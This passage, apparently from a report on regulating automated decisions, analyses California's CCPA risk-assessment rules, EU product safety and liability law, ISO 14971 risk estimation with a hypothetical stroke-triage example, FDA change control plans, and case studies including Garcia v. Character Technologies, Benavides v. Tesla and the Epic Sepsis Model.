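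The CCPA also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so a bank that scores loan applicants may often be exempt even though the rules list lending among the decisions that need an assessment. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, the CCPA's limits leave many automated systems outside California's rules. Unlike most state privacy laws, however, the CCPA protects employees and job applicants.

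Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business must carry out a risk assessment before it does any of the following:

1. sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising;
2. processes sensitive information, such as health data or precise location, except for certain routine personnel tasks;
3. uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision;
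4. infers traits such as ability, reliability or health by systematically observing applicants, students or workers;
5. infers such traits from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or food pantry;
6. uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognises faces or emotions or profiles people's bodies.

A significant decision is one that provides or denies lending or other financial services, housing, education, work, pay or health care. Technology counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it replaces human decision-making or the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

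Suppose the delivery company with the résumé-ranking tool were in California. If its recruiters open only the top-ranked résumés, the tool alone rejects everyone else, and the company probably needs a risk assessment. If a trained recruiter reads every résumé next to its score, the tool does not count as ADMT, even though the recruiter may still follow the ranking nearly every time. New York City's hiring-audit law has a similar weakness.

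The fourth activity has no exception for human involvement. A for-profit college that monitors exams by webcam must assess the risks even if a lecturer reviews every flag. The company that built the software probably needs its own assessment under the sixth activity, because it used recordings of people to train a system that analyses eye movements.

### Deadlines

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New activity | Assess before it starts |
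| Activity that began before 2026 and continues | Assess by 31 December 2027 |
| No change | Review at least every three years |
| Material change | Update as soon as feasible, within 45 days at most |
| Assessments from 2026 and 2027 | Report to the agency by 1 April 2028 |
| Later assessments | Report by 1 April of the following year |
| Request from the agency or attorney general | Submit the full report within 30 days |

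A change is material if it creates or increases a harm or makes a safeguard less effective. Raising the résumé tool's deduction for career gaps to the maximum would probably be material. The company could still use the new setting for six weeks before updating its assessment.

The yearly report to the agency contains little about risk. It gives the number of assessments for each activity, the categories of data involved, and an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury that the business carried out the assessments. The agency can at least see which businesses report no assessments of automated decisions, and question those it expected to report some.

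### What the assessment contains

The business must identify nine things, but its written report need include only seven of them:

| Element | In the written report? |
|---|---|
| Specific purpose of the processing | Yes |
| Categories of data, and the minimum needed | Yes |
| How the processing works, including the logic and limitations of any ADMT used for a significant decision | Yes |
| Benefits to the business, consumers, others and the public | No |
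| Harms to consumers' privacy, and their causes | No |
| Planned safeguards | Yes |
| Whether the business will go ahead | Yes |
| Who supplied the information | Yes |
| Who reviewed and approved the assessment, and when | Yes |

The report omits the two elements that the business has to weigh against each other. The California Privacy Protection Agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the official explanation of the final text, that it dropped the duty to document them in order to simplify implementation. A regulator who asks for the report may therefore learn that the business decided to go ahead but not what harm it expected. A careful business would still write down its reasoning, because otherwise it would struggle to prove that it had weighed the two.

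The rules define harm to privacy broadly. Their examples include unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities, damage to reputation and emotional distress. But the rules provide only that a business "may consider" these harms, so an employer could argue that it did not have to look at discrimination in particular.

The employees who handle the data must take part in the assessment. Consulting outsiders, such as bias experts or the people affected, is optional. At least one person who approves the assessment must have the authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead.

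The rules don't prescribe a method for weighing benefits against harms. Suppose the résumé tool saves six minutes on each of 450 applications, or 45 hours of recruiters' time, worth $1,800 at $40 an hour. The tool also shuts out 135 people with long career gaps, 115 of them women. Most people would find the harm greater, but the company does the weighing, and it might also count faster hiring and more reliable staff as benefits.

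### Whether a bad result stops the business

The final rules do not expressly require a business to stop processing personal information if the risks outweigh the benefits. Section 7154 states only that the "goal" of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing in that case. The "goal" wording comes from the CCPA, which the California Privacy Protection Agency quoted in its 2023 *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations (Excerpts)*.

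The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the first formal version, prohibited outright any processing that did more harm than good. In May 2025 the agency replaced the prohibition with the statutory goal and called the change a clarification. It was a large concession, because a business can now conclude that its system does more harm than good and still use it without clearly breaching section 7154.

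Section 7002 may still stop processing that a business's own assessment found to do more harm than good. It requires any use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, taking into account possible harm to consumers and the safeguards against it. A business with such a finding would struggle to defend its processing as proportionate, but the regulator would first need to learn of the finding, which may not be in the report.

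### What suppliers must tell their customers

Under Section 7153, a business that supplies automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to another business for significant decisions must give that customer "all facts available to the business" that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. The duty covers only ADMT trained on personal information, so it excludes a scoring formula that an expert wrote by hand.

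If the résumé vendor had tested the maximum deduction and found that it excluded everyone with a long gap, it would probably have to tell the delivery company. The company must identify the causes of any harm it finds, and it can hardly do that without knowing how the settings affect different applicants. This weakens an argument the vendor might make, that the company does not need results by sex because discrimination is only one of the harms the company may consider.

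| Law | What the developer must disclose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Available facts that the customer needs for its assessment | No duty to test |
| Colorado's repealed 2024 Act | Known and foreseeable risks, evaluation methods, and information for the customer's assessment | Only as far as feasible |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Known limitations and risks, and information for the customer's notices | No duty to test |
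| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Instructions based on required testing and risk management | Results for particular groups only when appropriate |

California's duty is simpler than the others and in one respect stronger than Colorado's current law, because it depends on what the customer needs to assess risk. Like Colorado's law, however, it gives suppliers an incentive not to test. The CCPA's provision on risk assessments also does not require a business to divulge trade secrets, so suppliers may claim trade secrecy to withhold test results.

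For section 7153 to apply, the supplier must also be a business under the CCPA. A start-up with $5 million in revenue and data on few people may have no duty to its customers under that section, even if much larger employers use its tool. Those employers would still have to assess the risk, so their contracts should require the supplier to provide the facts they need.

From 2027, people will generally be able to opt out of automated significant decisions. An employer need not offer an opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception without test results takes a considerable legal risk, which gives employers another reason to ask for them.

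### How the agency narrowed the rules

The agency first asked for comments in February 2023 and proposed formal rules in November 2024. It made most of its cuts in May 2025:

| Matter | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions | Covers only tools that replace or substantially replace them |
| Decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Leaves these out |
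| Profiling | Included behavioural advertising and public places | Covers work, education and sensitive locations |
| Training | Included generative models and deepfakes | Covers a shorter list of intended uses |
| Accuracy and discrimination checks on ADMT | Business had to identify its evaluations and safeguards | Optional safeguard |
| Yearly filing | Shortened versions of the assessments | Counts and a declaration |
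| Full report on request | Within 10 business days | Within 30 calendar days |

Business groups had pressed for these changes. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to narrow the rules. Unions and privacy groups objected that employers could escape the narrower definition by adding a human reviewer.

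The cuts did not satisfy every business. One commenter in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* warned that the narrower text could still cover routine software for hiring, safety tracking and bonuses. The agency made no further substantive changes, and its board adopted the rules 5–0 in July 2025, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

The agency estimated the whole package's direct cost to businesses over ten years at $9.725 billion before the May changes and $4.835 billion after them. Yearly cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the final figure. Risk assessments account for $621 million, or 13%, and the separate rules on notices, opt-outs and access for ADMT account for $448 million.

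Weakening the risk assessments accounted for little of the estimated savings. The agency estimated that its changes cut the hours for each assessment by 10% and the number of businesses that need one by 2%. Those figures imply a saving of roughly $80 million, less than 2% of the total reduction in costs. Much of the rest came from the audits, partly because the agency corrected an assumption about security work that businesses should already have been doing. The cost estimates are therefore a weak reason for removing the harms and benefits from the written report.

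The estimated benefits are even less informative. The agency raised its ten-year estimate from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the rules had become weaker. The estimate counts only the losses that businesses avoid through better cybersecurity. It puts no value on fairer hiring decisions, so it cannot be used to judge whether assessing automated decisions is worth the cost.

### Since January 2026

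Businesses with older systems have until the end of 2027 to assess them, and the agency will not receive its first yearly reports until 2028. There is therefore no body of results yet for judging the assessments.

The California Privacy Protection Agency is already revising the rules. Its *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists amendments to the section on submitting risk assessments, within a package mainly about browser signals that tell websites not to sell a person's data. The agency opened the formal comment period on 4 December (*CalPrivacy Releases Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action for Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS)*, 2026).

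The agency has continued to enforce other parts of privacy law. For example, a Virginia data broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The agency's first audit of a whole sector may matter more for risk assessments. It covers how transport, delivery and other gig platforms handle consumers' and workers' data, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*.

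A gig platform makes a significant decision when it automatically suspends a driver or sets the pay for a trip. Assigning a trip to a driver is not a significant decision if the driver is an independent contractor, because the agency limited that part of the definition to employees. But if the platform tracks drivers' movements to infer how reliable they are, it must conduct a risk assessment regardless of how it uses the result.

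Congress could still override the rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI and automated decision systems, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws cannot cancel a state rule by itself.

The agency removed the words "artificial intelligence" from its rules, as Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) notes. That would not necessarily protect the rules from a federal law overriding state AI laws, because such a law could cover automated decisions too, as the House's version did. It would probably leave the assessments for selling personal data in place, but a federal privacy law that overrode state privacy laws could remove those too.

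A free speech challenge is also possible. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a different California assessment duty, which required online services to judge whether they might expose children to harmful content. The court objected to making companies give opinions on speech, but suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be lawful. Assessing whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women seems much closer to measuring risk than to giving an opinion on speech.

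## Risk analysis in product safety and product liability law

Engineers were studying how products such as kettles, lathes and pacemakers might hurt people long before legislators considered the same risk from AI. AI laws take much of their vocabulary from this work, including "hazard", "foreseeable misuse" and "residual risk". They also adopt its rule that a maker should change the design first, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings last.

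A single-use syringe illustrates that order. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), India's edition of international guidance for device makers, says the maker can design the syringe to destroy itself after one injection, make it obvious that the syringe has been used, or print a warning against reuse. The guidance also describes a single-use device whose users understood the warning, but some were still likely to ignore it. The maker must judge the risk of reuse by the same criteria as any other risk, and may need measures beyond the label. Article 9 of the EU AI Act is less clear about whether developers must reduce the risks of misuse or only estimate them.

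### The internal risk analysis for consumer products

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023) applies to consumer products, and to risks from them, that more specific EU safety laws do not cover. It has applied since 13 December 2024. Under the regulation, a product is safe if its normal or reasonably foreseeable use presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety.

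The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret the Regulation as covering apps, chatbots and low-risk AI products. They also count risks to mental health, such as a design that causes anxiety or poor sleep.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis. Among other things, it has to consider:

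- the product's design, technical features and instructions;
- how the product and others that people use with it may affect each other;
- who will use it, with particular attention to children, older people and people with disabilities;
- whether its appearance invites a use that the maker did not intend;
- cybersecurity, where the nature of the product requires it;
- any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", also where relevant.

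Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for adults, with cartoon characters. The characters will attract children, so the company has to analyse the risks to them even though its terms exclude children. Lonely users may talk to the chatbot until three in the morning, and some will mention suicide. An update to the underlying model could change how the chatbot responds. The Commission's optional template has a separate entry for each risk, with a description and the measures taken against it. The Commission thinks the file should list every risk the company has identified, however small. The company must keep the file up to date and available to the authorities for ten years after the product reaches the market.

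If the product meets a European standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, the law presumes that it is safe for the risks the standard covers. The company must do its own full analysis of any other risks. After the sale, it must investigate complaints and report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone.

The Regulation is more lenient than Article 9 in one respect. A product does not count as dangerous merely because a safer version is feasible or a competitor sells one, whereas Article 9 requires developers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. But consumers, unlike a bank or university deploying high-risk AI, have no duty to assess risks, so the manufacturer has to anticipate their behaviour without help from a second organisation.

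### From hazard to harm

Risk analysis methods are most developed for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually known as ISO 14971, distinguishes three ideas that people conflate in everyday language. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment.

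The guidance explains the difference using the example of a mains wire under a device's cover. Four things must happen before anyone is in danger: the insulation cracks (probability 0.01), it falls off the wire (0.1), the user turns the device on and the bare wire becomes live (0.1), and the user takes off the cover (0.1). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000, which is P1, the probability of the hazardous situation.

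The user might still not touch the wire. P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to a given harm, and in the guidance it is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives the probability of each harm, which is one in 100 million for death.

Splitting the probability in two helps a maker see what each measure would achieve. Better insulation lowers P1. An alarm that warns the user after the cover comes off lowers P2. A lower voltage makes the shock less severe.

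A maker may not have the figures needed for this multiplication. If it can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance suggests setting the other to 1, the worst case. The guidance treats any estimate of the probability of software failure as doubtful, because a bug is present in every copy and stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. A maker that cannot estimate the probability of harm at all should judge the risk by severity alone.

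An AI model that misses 6% of strokes may be working exactly as its developer built it, and the developer can measure that rate on past scans. Treating every AI error as an unpredictable software failure would ignore this useful data. But it would be worse to treat the measured error rate as the whole risk, because it doesn't account for bugs or for scans unlike those in the test.

### Software that flags suspected strokes

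A hypothetical company sells software that examines brain scans from emergency departments and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan. Brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked, so a patient whose scan waits may lose the ability to speak or walk.

| Term | In this example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Putting adults' emergency scans in order of urgency |
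| Foreseeable misuse | A tired doctor treats an unflagged scan as clear |
| Hazard | A wrong output |
| Hazardous situation | A stroke patient waits longer because flagged scans overtake theirs |
| Harm | Permanent disability that earlier treatment would have prevented |

Before it tests anything, the company sets the acceptable risk of permanent disability from the software at fewer than 10 people per 100,000 scans. Like the draft EU standard for AI, ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but lets the maker choose the acceptable level of risk. The guidance advises setting that level before the assessment starts.

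Of 100,000 scans, 5% show a stroke. The first version misses 10% of those, and 40% of the patients it misses wait longer than they would have without the software. P1 is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.002. Clinical studies suggest that the delay permanently disables one in ten of these patients, so P2 is 0.1. The probability of harm is P1 × P2, or 0.0002 per scan, which amounts to 20 people per 100,000 scans, twice the limit.

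The company retrains the model, which now misses 6% of strokes. That is still not enough, so the company adds a safeguard that limits how many flagged scans can overtake an unflagged one. The safeguard cuts the share of missed patients who wait longer from 40% to 20%.

| Per 100,000 scans | Strokes missed | Missed and delayed | Permanently disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 500 | 200 | 20 |
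| After retraining | 300 | 120 | 12 |
| With the safeguard | 300 | 60 | 6 |

Finally, the company puts a notice on the screen that an unflagged scan may still show a stroke. It sensibly leaves its risk estimates unchanged, since it has no evidence that busy doctors read the notice.

The result depends heavily on P2. If the company had no clinical studies and set P2 to 1, it would have to assume that 60 patients would be disabled, and it could not sell the software under its own criteria. The company also has to consider a fault in which the software stops receiving scans without warning. Nobody can say how often that will happen, but the consequences could be severe, so the software should sound an alarm whenever scans stop arriving.

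The result also depends on whom the company counts, as it does when a bank rates exposure in a fundamental rights impact assessment. On one of the guidance's sample scales, harm to 6 people in 100,000 scans is "occasional". But only 5,000 of those scans come from stroke patients, and harm to 6 in 5,000 is "frequent" on the same scale. The guidance allows makers to count per use, per device, per hour or within a population.

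### Overall residual risk and feedback from use

Each risk may be acceptable by itself even when the total is not. Retraining made the stroke software more sensitive, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 3,800 to 7,600 (from 4% to 8% of scans without a stroke). If one false alarm in 2,000 delays another urgent patient long enough to cause permanent disability, false alarms harm about four people. That is within the company's limit for a single risk, but missed strokes harm another six, so the total is about ten.

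ISO 14971 requires the maker to set out in advance how it will evaluate this overall residual risk, and allows different criteria from those used for individual risks. The maker might compare the ten people with those whom the software helps. If faster treatment prevents disability in 3% of the 4,700 patients whose strokes were correctly flagged, about 140 people benefit. Most hospitals would accept the risk on those terms, although the ten are not among the people helped. Once the maker has judged the overall risk acceptable, it must disclose the residual risks to users.

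The standard leaves the decision to use a device on a particular patient to the people treating that patient. The maker does not control that decision. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient has suddenly lost the use of one arm can read the scan at once, whatever the software does.

The figures remain forecasts until hospitals use the product. ISO 14971 requires makers to actively collect and review information from use. Under the guidance, they should ask users for feedback as well as wait for complaints, and consider monitoring new technology more closely. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a webinar document from the standards body BSI, recommends regular reviews that check the maker's pre-sale assumptions against data gathered after sale.

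Complaints are a poor way to find these missed cases, because doctors rarely notice a missing flag. The company needs hospitals to compare their final diagnoses with the software's output. Suppose they do, and at hospitals with only one radiologist on duty at night, half of the missed patients wait longer instead of a fifth. The rate of permanent disability there is 15 per 100,000 scans, which exceeds the limit. The company could not have measured this in its own laboratory. It can tighten the safeguard for those hospitals, but only if they share the data.

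### Planned changes to AI devices in the United States

Retraining is a problem for regulators who approve a device before sale. If every new version needs another review, makers will update less often and known errors will persist. But if new versions need no review, the device in use may eventually have little in common with the one the regulator examined.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through a predetermined change control plan. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan contain three things:

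- the changes the maker intends to make;
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new submission for each. Makers can use such plans in all three main routes to the US market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for those of the highest risk.

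The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) on 4 December 2024 and the current final version on 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The stroke company's plan might allow it to retrain the model every quarter on scans from new hospitals. Each version would have to miss no more than 6% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of other scans, on a fixed set of test scans and for every make of scanner. If a version failed, the company would keep using the previous one. The plan would not cover extending the software to children or to brain tumours.

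The plan requires a company to predict the effects of its own future decisions, which it controls better than almost anything else in the process. The EU AI Act's test for a substantial modification also depends partly on whether the developer planned for the change. The American system is weak in that the FDA approves a method but does not examine each result. If the company reuses the same test scans for years, it may tune the model to them, and the model could pass every test while getting worse on new patients. A good plan would require fresh test data at intervals.

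### When EU product law can replace AI Act duties

Stroke software is a medical device, so its maker must already manage risk under EU device law. If an outside body has to assess the software, the AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply from 2 August 2028. Makers have long complained about doing the same work twice.

Article 9(10) of the Act already lets a developer combine both processes. The July 2026 amendments go further by adding Article 2(13), which allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 on two conditions. An EU product law listed in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, must give equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

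A company cannot decide for itself that it meets these conditions. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each limit. Parliament or the Council can block these acts. The Commission must also publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027.

The amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that builds an industrial robot will then find its AI duties in the law it already follows, but whether those duties are equivalent to the AI Act's depends on what the Commission writes.

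### Whether product methods suit harms to rights

There is a strong case for relying on product law instead of the AI Act to address physical injury. Device makers have used ISO 14971 for years, and a second analysis of the same risks, such as missed strokes, would take engineers' time without protecting anyone. The legislators' explanation of the amendments is more cautious, presenting the AI Act as an addition to product law that deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency.

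Suppose that half of the 5,000 stroke patients are women, and that 200 of the 300 missed strokes are in women. On the earlier assumptions, the missed strokes permanently disable four women and two men. The total is still six, so the software passes the company's test. ISO 14971 allows the company to set a separate limit for women, and a careful company would. But the standard defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment, so unequal treatment is not a harm in itself. A company could therefore meet the definition by counting the six injuries, without investigating why twice as many women as men are injured.

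The two probabilities are also hard to apply to rights. A live wire harms nobody until someone touches it, so P2 is usually well below 1. But if a university unlawfully films a student's bedroom, the violation occurs as soon as the camera is on. P2 is then always 1, and the only ways to reduce the risk are to film fewer people, record less, or stop.

Product methods can still be useful for protecting rights. Tracing the sequence of events, for example, would help an employer see how a default setting, an unusual group of applicants and a hurried recruiter combine to exclude women. The danger is importing product law's definition of harm along with its methods. When the Commission decides which duties to limit, it could compare the laws harm by harm. Device law may well match Article 9 on injury but fall short on discrimination, in which case a developer should be able to drop the duplicate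 safety analysis and keep the discrimination analysis. The second condition, on the overall level of protection, is a good argument against accepting a match on safety alone, even though the "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights" could be read to allow it.

### Liability and the manufacturer's control

Product safety law is meant to prevent injuries, while product liability law determines who pays for them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

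The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer is liable without fault, so an injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

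Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence suits a ladder, which its maker cannot repair remotely, much better than software that changes every month, so the new Directive relies on "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies, or agrees to, a component, an update or a modification, or if it is merely able to supply updates.

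While that control lasts, the manufacturer cannot rely on the date of sale if the defect comes from:

- the software, including an update or upgrade;
- the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe;
- a digital service on which the product depends;
- a substantial modification.

Suppose the stroke company releases an update in 2028 that makes the software miss more strokes on one make of scanner. The company cannot defend itself by proving that the version it sold in 2027 worked well. Nor can it use that defence if it learns of a dangerous flaw and does not fix it. According to the recitals, the Directive does not itself oblige companies to provide updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary one may be liable for the resulting harm. If the company supplied the update and the hospital never installed it, the hospital's failure to do so was outside the company's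 control.

Control also affects what the company should have known. A manufacturer is exempt if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may remove this defence in some cases. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew, and covers the whole period of control. If research published in 2029 shows a new way for scanners to mislead such software, the company can no longer call the problem undiscoverable. This is stricter than asking what a careful company would have foreseen, because a careful company may still miss an obscure paper.

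The recitals treat a product substantially modified through continuous learning after sale as a new product from the moment of the change. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings do not remove liability for a defective product either.

The hospital has a much smaller role under the Directive. It becomes a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. Otherwise, the patient has to sue the hospital under national law. If a radiologist's carelessness and a software defect together caused the injury, the patient can still recover the full amount from the company. Colorado's rules on dividing fault, by contrast, do not themselves create joint liability.

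### When a court may presume a defect

Proving that a neural network was defective would be hopeless for most patients. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
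- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

A separate rule applies when the company has disclosed its evidence but the claimant still faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. Under the recitals, machine learning is a source of such complexity, and claimants can establish these difficulties without explaining how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

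The second situation in the list connects liability to risk assessment. If the stroke company never carried out the safety tests that EU law requires, the patient could use that breach to establish the presumption. The same may be true if the product lacks the legally required means of recording its operation, an example given in the recitals. A company that did the required work can use its file as a defence, although a frank file can also help the claimant. It is harder to punish a company for a vague file that it hands over promptly, because it has disclosed everything it has.

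### Duties to assess compared with liability

| Matter | Duty to assess | Liability for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Before sale, and during use | After someone suffers damage |
| Position of a careful company | Has met its duty | May still have to pay |
| What an injured person gets | Nothing directly | Compensation |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy | Counts under the EU AI Act | Does not count by itself |
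| Who has to act | Company, under a regulator's supervision | Injured person |

Liability should encourage prevention too, because companies want to avoid paying damages, and it covers risks that regulators did not list. But its effect depends on people recognising that a product injured them, which can be hard, as the stroke software example shows. Suppose 30 of the 60 patients with delayed treatment end up permanently disabled, including the six disabled by the delay and 24 who would have been disabled anyway. The company can count the six in its risk analysis without identifying them, but in court it can reply to each of the 30 that there is only a 20% chance that the delay caused the disability. If a patient first establishes a defect, the Directive's presumption that the defect caused the disability may apply, since disability is a typical result of late treatment. The company could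 try to rebut that presumption with the same 20% figure.

Patients' claims may fail before that stage, because a missed stroke does not prove a defect. The public can hardly expect software to catch every stroke, and a court might find that software that misses 6% of them is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The patients whose strokes were missed would then bear the residual risk that the company judged acceptable, and they would receive no compensation.

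The Directive's definition of damage leaves a larger gap. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. The recitals state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. A qualified applicant who is refused a mortgage because of a faulty credit score therefore has no claim under the Directive, though other laws may provide one. For most of the uses in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring, lending and exams, the Directive will seldom give developers a reason to reduce risk, so protection depends more on the duty to assess it.

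### Two American cases

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. To decide whether a design is defective, courts commonly consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts long hesitated to treat software as a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a companion chatbot company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge also allowed a negligence claim, because Florida law imposes a duty on those whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk. The ruling decided only that the claims could go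 forward, and other courts need not follow it. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could foresee driver inattention and should have designed the system to guard against it. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

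Tesla instructed drivers to stay attentive, so the driver misused the system, but any maker of such a system should expect that kind of misuse. A developer that restricts a tool's use in the manual without changing its design runs a similar risk. The verdict came six years after the crash, too late to influence the design of the car that killed Benavides.

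## A sepsis prediction model and what its developer and the hospitals could each know

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and is often fatal. The model is a useful test case for the rule that each party should answer for the risks it controls, because outside researchers have measured the model's errors, and both the developer and the hospitals had some control over those errors.

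Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it uses information in a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A score at or above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. Prompt treatment saves lives, so an alert is most valuable when it comes before a doctor suspects sepsis.

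### The Michigan study

Epic reported that the model had an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of only 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

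| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 (33%) | 1,709 (67%) | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 (17%) | 29,775 (83%) | 35,903 |
| All | 6,971 (18%) | 31,484 (82%) | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Many of the 843 correct alerts were of little use, because only 183 were for patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

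These figures do not show how many patients the model harmed. A missed case harms a patient only if staff wait for an alert instead of using their own judgement, and the researchers did not measure how often staff did this.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that each hospital has to set its own threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms.

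Epic was right that the hospital chooses the threshold, but a different threshold would not have solved the problem. The AUC measures performance across all possible thresholds, so changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Michigan could have caught more cases by lowering its threshold, but that would have added to the 6,128 false alarms.

A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

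Hospital staff assign billing codes after treatment, so the codes record which patients the hospital treated and billed as sepsis cases. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects a serious infection already, so the order is a good predictor of a sepsis code, but an alert based on it gives the doctor little new information. A model can therefore score well against billing codes while warning doctors too late.

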